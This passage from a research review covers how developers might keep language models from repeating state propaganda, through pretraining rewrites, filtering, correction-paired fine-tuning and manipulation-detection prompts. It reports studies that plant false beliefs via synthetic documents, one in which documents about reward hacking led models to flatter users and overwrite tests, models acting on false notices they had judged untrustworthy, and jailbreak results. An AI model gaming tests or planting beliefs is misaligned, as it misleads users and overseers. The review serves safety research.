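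When the researchers used the tags only in fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the maths training, almost four times as often as when the tags were in the pretraining data. This supports their broader argument that what a model learns in pretraining survives later training better than what it learns in fine-tuning.

The larger problem for narratives is that the test measures attack success, which falls whenever a model refuses, so a model that refused every question about NATO would get a perfect score. The ablation doesn't show that a model trained on rewritten text explains a false story better than one trained on raw text.

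The closest check used 300 harmless requests on sensitive or controversial subjects. The paper describes the results inconsistently. The introduction says that needless refusals modestly reduced helpfulness, while the results section says that safety pretraining does not reduce helpfulness and may increase it. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the safety-pretrained models did about as well as models trained on raw text.

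### When to introduce the rewritten text

Some of the same researchers later studied whether the timing matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model on the rewritten texts and refusals from the start, two others on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth on only safe text throughout.

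With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After harmless fine-tuning on maths, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was generally better, presumably because the model then has longer to learn what the harmfulness tag means. Against automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, however, SafeBeam worked better in the models that started at 20% or 60%.

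Models that started seeing safety data earlier also saw more of it, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues note that more data did not always make the model safer, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. They suspect that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, but they have not tested this.

For manipulative narratives, the results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, matter more than the safety scores, because a model needs facts to rebut a false story. The model trained on rewritten text from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly. Models trained on rewritten text starting 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining scored 10.0% and 5.8%, and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Average scores across all the capability tests barely differed, and even 12.7% is low. But the pattern is what one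 would expect if rewriting preserves facts that filtering removes.

### The best case for filtering

Filtering seems to work much better when the target is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the subject.

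Their filter has two stages. A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 biology papers. A small classifier then checked whether each document containing at least two of these terms was really about the dangerous subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage.

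The researchers measured knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark also used in unlearning research. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a model with a somewhat weaker filter scored 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge, with scores of 45.7% and 44.7% on a standard test.

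The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than the unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, but these models still lagged behind the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

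Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

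The researchers also replaced the filtered material with false biology, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain. It wasn't, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Training a model on an invented replacement for a removed narrative may therefore not keep the original out.

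### Why narratives are harder to filter

These results seem to contradict Safety Pretraining, where removing harmful text made the model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents. They doubt it works for propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts.

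To test this, they attacked two of the models from Safety Pretraining, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the bad behaviour. The evidence comes from two small models, but it is consistent with their hypothesis.

Repeating a political narrative involves both. The model has to know the story, but the harm comes from its tendency to present the story as true. The knowledge is also common. A word list can find papers on a dangerous virus because few other documents use the same terms, but "NATO", "Russia" and "Ukraine" appear in nearly every text about the war. Propaganda and fact-checks about the war share a vocabulary, so a classifier has to judge what each text endorses, and in *SWARM* smaller models often misjudged this.

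A model might also assemble the narrative from accurate parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports something similar in image generators. Even with no unsafe pictures in the training data, 9.6% of the output was unsafe in one setting and 23.1% in another, apparently because the models combined harmless elements into harmful scenes. A language model that has read that NATO expanded, that Russia objected and that Russia then invaded has most of what it needs to write that NATO forced the invasion, whereas nobody can work out the details of a laboratory technique in this way.

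O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use harmful information supplied in the prompt, and this weakness is also more serious for narratives than for biology. They note that a search tool adds little danger in biology when the person could have run the same search without the model. A user's question about propaganda often contains the whole story, and a filtered model may be no better at rebutting it than one that has unlearned it.

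Nor does removing text guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point mathematically. If a filter removes every harmful document in a sample, then

I(D; Θ) = 0

where D is the harmful sample, Θ is the model's weights and I is the information they share. The weights then reveal nothing about the removed documents. But the equation puts no limit on how fast the model could learn from those documents afterwards, since the safe text may already have taught it most of what it needs. For biology the missing part is large and expensive to supply. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP data and tests. Propaganda, by contrast, is free.

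Even harmless training can reduce the benefit of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe output for every version of the model. O'Brien's models did not show this effect, which again fits the idea that filtering lasts better for specific knowledge than for general behaviour.

Developers have commercial reasons to filter lightly too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computing power, the most capable models came from unfiltered data. That finding concerns low-quality text, such as web junk. According to the paper, false text that looks exactly like good text could do damage, but little of it turned up in Common Crawl, the web archive used in the study. Professional propaganda is text of this kind, so the result is weak support for leaving it in the training data.

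Developers are also far from filtering narratives in practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The developer removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text but postponed filtering for individual kinds of harm until future models. It did most of its safety work after pretraining.

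Reflection AI also deleted duplicate and near-duplicate texts to stop the model memorising them. This may be the most useful kind of filtering against propaganda campaigns, many of which depend on volume. It would reduce the number of training articles from a network such as Pravda, whose sites republish the same ones, without anyone having to decide which account of the war is true. It would probably still miss reworded and translated copies.

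## Training on false claims paired with corrections

Developers can rewrite a model's pretraining text only if they train the model from scratch. They can fine-tune a finished model on false claims, each paired with a correction, which Raza and colleagues call model immunisation. This is a simple form of contextualisation. The early results look good, but when other researchers trained models on false documents that carried a clear warning, the models still came to treat many of the falsehoods as true.

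### How model immunisation works

Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had judged false. The political claims came from LIAR, a dataset of statements rated by PolitiFact. The health claims came from Health Feedback, a network of scientists, and the science claims came from Snopes and the news agency AFP. The researchers paired each claim with a correction based on the fact-checkers' work. They mixed the pairs with 30,609 questions and answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The pairs make up exactly 5% of the examples, but perhaps not 5% of the text, and the proposal defines the dose as a share of the text.

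The paper describes a training objective that penalises the model for endorsing a claim. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty and makes agreement less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability that the model replies with the correction.

The proposal sets four conditions. The dose of false claims must be large enough to have an effect, but not so large that the model learns to produce misinformation. Every claim needs an explicit label and a correction, since without them the training text is just misinformation. Developers must quarantine the claims, storing them separately with a record of each claim's origin, so that the model can never retrieve them as facts. The claims must cover many subjects, languages and manipulation techniques, so that the model can recognise patterns in claims it hasn't seen. Developers would add "boosters" as new falsehoods spread.

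Raza and colleagues argue that existing methods don't directly teach models to reject falsehoods. When people rate a model's answers, they weigh truth against other qualities they like, such as a helpful tone. Filtering falsehoods out of the training data gives the model no practice in rejecting them.

Sander van der Linden, a leading prebunking researcher and co-author of the YouTube trials, has since backed the idea in *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, written with Yara Kyrychenko and published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups that paper with the work of Raza and colleagues as immunisation during training.

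### Results on four models

Raza and colleagues trained four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights (Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) on false claims paired with corrections. The models' average rejection rate on 200 false claims left out of training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by half a point on average.

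Every model improved on both tests of truthfulness. The gains are oddly uniform, since three of the four models each rejected exactly 63 more claims than before. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance from run to run. But the random choice of 200 claims could not explain a gain of 30 points.

The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims in training | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
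|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (untreated) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Doubling the dose from 10% to 20% led the model to reject only three more claims out of 200, while its MMLU score fell to 3.2 points below the untreated model's, which is why the recommended dose is 5 to 10%. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers raised the dose. Reaching 20% with 1,611 claims requires either repeating claims or using far fewer SQuAD questions, and either change could affect the scores.

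The researchers trained a model on health claims alone to test whether the effect carries over to other subjects. It rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The untreated models had rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed set, so the effect probably did carry over in part, but the extent is unclear because the paper gives no untreated rate for each subject. The model's rejection rate was lowest for political claims, which is a reason to include political examples in training when political narratives are the target.

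### What the scores may hide

The rejection test has the same weakness as the NewsGuard audits, because all 200 claims were false. The training data could well push a model towards rejecting everything, because every claim in it is false and the SQuAD questions ask for information rather than a verdict. The model is therefore never trained to confirm a surprising claim that is true.

Raza and colleagues don't report how often their models rejected true claims, so the increase in rejected false claims from 45.8% to 76.0% could mean that the models became more suspicious without becoming more skilled. If the untreated models rejected 10% of true claims and the immunised ones rejected 32%, for example, z(H) and z(F) would both have risen by 0.81, and d′, the signal detection measure of skill, would be unchanged. The gain on TruthfulQA is somewhat better evidence of skill, but doubt also raises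 scores on that test, since the popular answer to its questions is usually wrong.

The rejection rate is also a poor measure of the quality of the answers. The proposal counts both corrections and refusals to engage as successes, and the paper doesn't report whether the corrections were accurate or explained how the claim persuades people. It calls for new tests of four abilities: declining to endorse a falsehood, declining to write misinformation on request, correcting a false premise in a question, and doing all of this with unfamiliar kinds of claims. The experiments test only the first and, in part, the last. Correcting the premise matters most for an ordinary user who asks why NATO forced Russia to invade.

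The researchers compared immunised models with untreated ones, but had no control group that received the same amount of fine-tuning without the false claims. The dosage table shows that rejection rose with the dose, which suggests that the claims had an effect, but a control group would have settled the question. The researchers also did not fine-tune the immunised models further to see whether the effect lasts. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and started from a low baseline. The chatbots in NPR's 2026 test already debunked most of the narratives, so a current model may benefit less.

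### Planting a false belief

The strongest evidence against training on labelled falsehoods comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which compared several ways of making a model believe a false fact. Safety researchers would like to do this reliably, for example to build test models with known peculiarities. Synthetic document fine-tuning worked best.

For each fact, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and came up with ideas for each type. It wrote the documents and revised them to support the fact more clearly and consistently. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to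 predict the text, as in pretraining.

The researchers chose 24 false claims of varying plausibility. "Egregious" ones contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which the force weakens with the cube of the distance. Subtler ones include Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others concern recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, when he actually joined it.

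A model can repeat a sentence without ever using it, so the researchers measured belief in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked for its real view, had it look for errors in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue with it for four turns.
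- **Internal activity.** They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, then checked how the probes classified the planted fact.

The planted beliefs mostly persisted in the model's answers, except for the egregious facts. Giving the model more time to reason barely weakened them, and training on English documents also changed its answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Larger models adopted the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. A system prompt that asserted the same facts also changed the model's answers, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged.

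"Belief" here is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour and activity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a planted belief is as hard to verify as any other, since the model may be playing a role or may act on the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues saw this in the model that had learned the false law of gravity, which used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. For propaganda, the model's behaviour matters more than whether it really believes the false story, since a user who gets that story in an ordinary answer is misled either way.

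### Warnings that did not work

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of labelling the training text as false. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had made the document up to give language models a false belief. A longer version of the notice also summarised the false story and listed which parts were wrong. They repeated the experiment with simulated conversations in which the assistant asserted the false claim, and with instructions to pretend that the claim was true.

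| Training text | What accompanied the false fact | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A short notice of falsity | Weaker for egregious facts, little or no change for others |
| Documents | A notice listing the false parts | The same |
| Documents | A note calling it a fake from "Makebelievistan" | The same |
| Documents | An instruction to pretend | No belief in egregious facts, weaker on one test for others |
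| Conversations | A notice in the user's message or the reply | Weaker for egregious facts, no change for others |
| Conversations | An instruction to pretend | No belief once the instruction was gone |

When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and identified the text as false. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they used it and learned the false claims anyway.

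This suggests that labeling propaganda and leaving it in the training data may not work. Manipulative narratives usually rest on true events and sound reasonable, so they resemble the plausible false claims, for which the notices failed, more than the false law of gravity. Throughout the study, the higher the probability the original model assigned to a false statement, the more firmly the training usually instilled it.

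Naming a disreputable source may not help much either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this hardly changed how strongly the model believed the claims. They didn't test sources that a model has learned to distrust, such as a sanctioned website, but the result gives no reason to assume that the model will discount a story because of who published it.

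### What the model learns to write

The results of Raza and colleagues and of Slocum and colleagues may be compatible, because the two designs train the model to produce different things. In both cases, training reduces a loss of the form

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns it given the preceding tokens. The developer sets mₜ to 1 for tokens the model should learn to generate, and masks tokens it should use only as context by setting mₜ to 0.

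A false document with a notice contains one or two sentences of warning and several hundred tokens that assert the falsehood. Nearly every term in the loss therefore trains the model to make the false story more likely. The model could in principle learn to write the story only after a notice, but the loss does not reward it for doubting the story elsewhere. In an immunisation example, the false claim comes from the user and the reply corrects it. If the developer masks the claim, only the correction contributes to the loss.

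Slocum and colleagues' experiments with conversations support this explanation. The notices failed in conversations too, so a question-and-answer format alone doesn't protect the model when the reply asserts the falsehood. In conversations without notices, the model adopted the false fact about as firmly as it did from documents when the researchers trained on both sides of the conversation, but less firmly when they masked the user's messages. The model can evidently learn from text attributed to the user. Raza and colleagues don't state whether they masked the false claims.

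This explanation is only a possibility, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Slocum and colleagues gave the model 40,000 documents about a single falsehood, and belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Raza and colleagues used 1,611 different claims with one correction each. Immunisation may be harmless because each falsehood appears so rarely in training. Professionals had also already debunked the claims Raza and colleagues used, so the model's pretraining data may have included the rebuttals.

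A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same plausible false facts, one on documents with notices and the other on an equal amount of text in which replies correct the facts. Running Slocum and colleagues' belief tests on both copies would show whether the training design affects belief in the facts. Neither study ran these tests on an immunised model.

When the training conversations included an instruction to pretend, the model learned to assert the false fact but stopped as soon as the researchers removed the instruction. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Similarly, if every example of a correction begins with an instruction to act as a fact-checker, the model may learn to correct false claims only when it sees that instruction.

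Training can also teach a model to treat a statement differently when it carries a marker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat statements inside a special tag in the prompt as true. For facts that were not in the training data, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The models' internal activity showed almost no sign that they registered the tagged statements as false. The training carried over better to new facts when the examples were more varied, which supports Raza and colleagues' demand for diversity, although learning to disbelieve marked text may be harder than learning to believe it.

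### Describing bad behaviour can induce it

Explanatory text about the model itself carries another risk. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by altering the tests that check a program. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often does this. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, but the models became more likely to flatter users and sometimes tried to overwrite tests. Further training of the kind that commercial models receive removed the most serious behaviour.

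The finding suggests that, as a precaution, training examples shouldn't say that chatbots often repeat a story, though they can say that a government or a website promotes it. It doesn't imply that training a model on a history of Soviet propaganda makes it produce propaganda, because the documents described an AI's character.

### What a safe training example looks like

These findings suggest a format, although no study has tested it as a whole. The false claim should appear only in the user's question, which the developer should mask during training. The reply should never assert the claim, even briefly before rebutting it. The rule from Safety Pretraining that every sentence must be safe when read alone is useful for writing these replies. The reply should also explain why the claim is false, since a model trained on bare rejections will probably produce them.

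Take the narrative from the LENS experiment in which the United States uses Taiwan for its own ends and will abandon it. The masked question could be: "Why does America treat Taiwan as a pawn that it's going to abandon?" The model would then train on this reply:

> Nobody knows whether the United States would defend Taiwan in a war, so the question treats a prediction as a fact. Chinese state media promote the idea that Washington will abandon Taiwan, which can make resistance to China seem pointless. People who distrust Washington, including some in Taiwan, point out that it ended its defence treaty with the island in 1980. But a 1979 US law provides for arms sales to Taiwan, and presidents of both parties have approved them, though the law does not oblige the United States to fight. Calling Taiwan a "pawn" also ignores the Taiwanese, who elect their own government and decide how to defend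 themselves.

The reply identifies the false presupposition, the loaded word and who benefits from the story, and it keeps what is true in the story. It doesn't claim that the United States will certainly defend Taiwan, which would replace one unsupported prediction with another.

Each example of this kind needs a counterpart in which an equally hostile question is based on something true. Kanaan and colleagues did this when they trained models to refuse requests based on false notices and to carry out genuine ones. Here the question could be: "Why did Washington walk out on its defence treaty with Taiwan?" The reply should confirm the premise before dealing with the wording:

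> The United States did end the treaty. It gave a year's notice when it moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing at the start of 1979. The treaty allowed either side to leave this way, though "walk out" may suggest that Washington broke the agreement.

Without such counterparts, the model could reduce its loss by learning to object to any question that sounds hostile.

The developer should vary the wording, the narrative and the form of the reply, and leave the system prompt out of many of the examples so that the habit doesn't depend on one. Ordinary text needs to make up most of the training data, because a model trained mainly on rebuttals about Taiwan might bring up Chinese propaganda when someone asks for a recipe. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career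 in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages made such irrelevant mentions less common.

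## Teaching models to recognise manipulation, and whether they act on it

To explain how a false story persuades people, a model first has to recognise the technique. Most research on this ability changes the prompt, not the model's weights, so any benefit lasts only as long as the instruction is there. A model that recognises manipulation may also still act on it. When researchers gave models simulated tools for making payments and submitting forms, the models often took the action a false notice was meant to prompt, right after rating the notice untrustworthy.

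### How accurately models label techniques

Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, gave 17 chat models whole news articles and asked which of 14 propaganda techniques each article contained. They checked the answers against labels from professional annotators, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.64. It found 78% of the techniques the annotators had marked (its recall), but only 54% of the techniques it reported were ones they had marked (its precision). DeBERTa, a far smaller model fine-tuned on labelled articles, had an F1 of 0.63.

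Gemini's F1 was 0.94 for loaded language and 0.82 for name-calling, but only 0.43 for whataboutism (answering a criticism with a counter-accusation), 0.29 for false choices and 0.18 for appeals to popularity. The score for loaded language is less impressive because that technique was the most common in the articles, and a model that always reported it would probably score well too.

Asking for an explanation of each label often made the labels less accurate. When asked to explain its labels, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques instead of 71%, but its precision fell from 54% to 37% because it reported most of the techniques for most of the articles. Contextualisation may have the same problem, since it also asks the model to explain how a text manipulates its readers.

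The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may score higher. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

Trained people also find some techniques hard to recognise. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and in Russian Telegram posts. They had most trouble with techniques that resemble ordinary reasoning, such as whataboutism, false equivalence and causal oversimplification. For example, the claim that NATO forced Russia to invade Ukraine is a causal oversimplification, but to recognise it as one, a reader or a model has to know which other causes it leaves out.

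Small changes to the prompt can also change the results a great deal. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) added a description of each technique to the prompt in tests on machine-written text. Llama 3 8B's F1 for whataboutism rose from 0.11 to 0.70, while Gemma 2 27B's F1 for false choices fell from 1.00 to 0.53. These are old models, but a developer who writes a prompt for one model should retest it on the next.

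Even perfect labels for rhetorical techniques wouldn't show whether a text is false, because politicians also use loaded language and appeals to fear when they are telling the truth. Piskorski and colleagues found at least one technique in 50% of the sentences in the Bulgarian debates and 46% of those in the Polish ones. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a propaganda detector wrongly flagged 14.4% of the ordinary articles written by Llama 3.1 and 24.5% of those by Mistral 3. The flagged Llama articles contained an average of 2.6 rhetorical techniques, compared with 2.2 in the others.

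### The misinformation playbook

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing about persuasion techniques helps models and people judge claims that nobody has checked yet. The study began with 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages between January 2019 and April 2024. The fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims false or misleading and 4% true.

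GPT-4o read every claim in its original language and listed up to five persuasion tactics in each. Two researchers merged the roughly 28,000 differently worded tactics into 48 strategies, then sorted those into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Distorted information appeared in 34%, appeals to fear in 30%, and fabricated or unverified information in only 12%.

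The study also found that conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information tended to occur together, along with appeals to group identity and to what the audience already believes. Conspiracy theories tended to occur with fear and with fabrication in all 15 languages that had at least 3,000 claims.

The playbook describes what fact-checked claims look like. To judge a new claim, a reader also needs to know how often true claims use the same strategies. Bayes' rule shows why:

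odds that a claim is false, given the strategy = odds beforehand × P(strategy | false) / P(strategy | true)

If 65% of false claims and 60% of true ones appeal to an authority, such appeals are only 1.08 times as common in false claims, so finding one should hardly change anyone's view of whether a claim is false. The playbook gives frequencies in a collection of mostly false claims, so it provides little information about how often true claims make such appeals.

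### Five briefings for two models

Guo and colleagues therefore paired the playbook with a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true. They compared five conditions: no briefing, a question about accuracy, the reminder alone, the playbook alone, and the playbook with the reminder. In both playbook conditions, the model had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it.

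The main test used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model. It rated the believability of 240 false claims and 40 true ones from 1 to 7, each time playing one of 50 American adults whose profiles came from a real survey. The claims covered eight subjects from after October 2023, when the model's training data ended, such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the true ones came mostly from news reports and official sources.

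The table shows the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash cover only the 105 false claims on which it reported having no factual basis for a judgement. The last column gives the results of a later trial with human participants.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 | 2.05 |
| Question about accuracy | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
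| Reminder alone | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Playbook alone | 1.61 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| Playbook with reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

With the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini's average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones. If the briefing had only made the model more suspicious, both ratings would have fallen.

The playbook alone had the opposite effect on Gemini. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims stayed at 4.38. One possible reason is that the 48 strategies include "specificity", which means giving precise details to seem well researched. Accurate news reports also contain precise details, and many of the true claims in the test were full of dates and figures. With the reminder added, Gemini's rating of true claims rose to 5.40 and its rating of false ones fell to 3.44.

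Higham's objection to average ratings also applies here, since the gap between average ratings can widen merely because a judge uses more of the scale. Guo and colleagues checked for this by calculating the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one. For GPT-4o-mini, this was 68% without a briefing, 82% with the playbook alone and 81% with the playbook and the reminder. The playbook therefore improved GPT-4o-mini's judgement, while the reminder only spread its ratings further apart. For Gemini, the chance was 68% without a briefing, 60% with the playbook alone and 81% with both, so the reminder did improve its judgement.

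The models' version of the reminder also included extra guidance. It said that accurate reports cite experts and stir emotions too, told the model to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and asked it to be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and manipulative. The experiment can't show which of these instructions helped.

A bigger weakness is the choice of claims. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims with a list of persuasion strategies in its prompt, and most of those prompts also included information on how common the strategies are. The true claims are plain statements without loaded language, such as the theme of the 2024 meeting in Davos or the route of the Olympic boat parade. Rhetoric was therefore a much better sign of falsehood in this test than it is in a newspaper.

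The full briefing helped GPT-4o-mini somewhat more when it had less background knowledge. Its gap grew by 1.38 points on false claims for which it reported no factual basis and by 1.19 points on those where it reported general knowledge of the subject. This makes the playbook more useful for a breaking story than for a familiar narrative such as the NATO one, where a model can draw on training data about the war.

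### The same lesson for people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues gave the same five briefings to 749 American adults, who each rated 7 true and 13 false claims from the same set. People who got the playbook read about the 13 groups of strategies and practised on three claims with feedback.

The full briefing did not significantly improve their judgement on average. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than with no briefing (d = 0.15), which could easily be due to chance. The probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was narrowly statistically significant. But that result is fragile because it depended on removing three entries that had come through a leaked survey link.

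The briefing seemed to help with unfamiliar topics. For claims on topics participants said they hardly knew, the gap was 0.42 points wider than with no briefing (plausible range 0.03 to 0.80). For familiar topics, it was 0.04 points wider. The researchers had planned this comparison before the trial, but participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing might have influenced those ratings.

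The most encouraging result is that no group became more cynical about true claims. The average rating of these claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the researchers ruled out all but a small change. The playbook alone also did no harm, unlike in Gemini. With the full briefing, belief in false claims fell from 3.03 to 2.80. Technique videos have sometimes caused more false alarms than this, but the true claims here were probably easy to accept because they were plainly worded.

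The briefing was also demanding for human readers. About 15% of people assigned to read the playbook dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been unusually patient. They typically spent about half an hour on the whole survey. Few social media users would spend that long, but a developer can add the same text to a model's prompt at little cost.

### The playbook in an attacker's hands

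A guide to manipulation could also help someone write propaganda. To test this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 subjects with five levels of help. At the lowest level, the model got only a description of the subject. Higher levels added the list of strategies, then how common they are, then which ones tend to occur together. GPT-4o-mini rated the claims while playing the roles of 100 different people.

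The playbook made the claims slightly more believable. The average rating rose from 2.68 with no help to 2.94 with the patterns from the whole collection. Adding patterns specific to each topic did not raise it further. Real claims about the same subjects, taken from the fact-checkers' files, still scored higher, averaging 3.13.

Briefing the judge had a larger effect than helping the writer. Giving the judge the playbook and the reminder lowered the average rating of all the false claims by 0.60 points. The most believable group fell to about 2.36, below what an unbriefed judge gave claims written without help. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern on a sample of 500 claims. But the test contained only false claims, so it can't show whether the briefed judge got better at spotting them or just became more suspicious of all claims. No person rated any of these claims, so the test also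 doesn't show how much the playbook would help a propagandist persuade people.

Guo and colleagues release the briefings and writing prompts only on request because of the risk of misuse. That risk looks modest for a general explanation of techniques. GPT-4o had supplied the raw descriptions of the tactics, so most of the playbook's content was already available from the model. Organising this material raised believability by only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

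### Looking for malicious intent

A model can also ask what a text is trying to achieve. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, built a collection of 1,600 English news articles called MALINT. Trained annotators, working with professional fact-checkers, judged 584 of them to be disinformation and marked which of five aims each of these served:

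- undermining public institutions
- changing political views
- undermining international organisations and alliances
- promoting hostility between social groups
- promoting anti-scientific views

Portraying NATO as an aggressor that will drag peaceful states into war is one of their examples of undermining an alliance.

The researchers used these aims in a two-step prompt. In the first step, the model assesses whether the text serves each aim and gives its reasons. In the second, the researchers warn the model that the text may hide malicious intent, give it its own analysis, and ask whether the text is disinformation. They call this intent-based inoculation because, like a prebunk, it pairs a warning with a prepared defence.

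They tested it on five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, using three wordings of the basic question. Across five English datasets, the average F1 for detecting disinformation rose from 0.72 to 0.78. The gain was about as large on articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just remembering old fact-checks. The gain was larger for news articles than for social media posts, perhaps because a longer text reveals more about its purpose. In six other languages, the average improvement was about 20%. In Estonian, for example, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.89.

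These gains are surprising because the models were poor at identifying the aims. When they had to identify all of an article's aims at once, the best of the five large models, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.57. A small model the researchers fine-tuned scored 0.82, and a simple classifier based on word counts beat most of the large models. Detection was generally better when the model had identified the aim correctly, but the warning and the extra reasoning may account for part of the gains.

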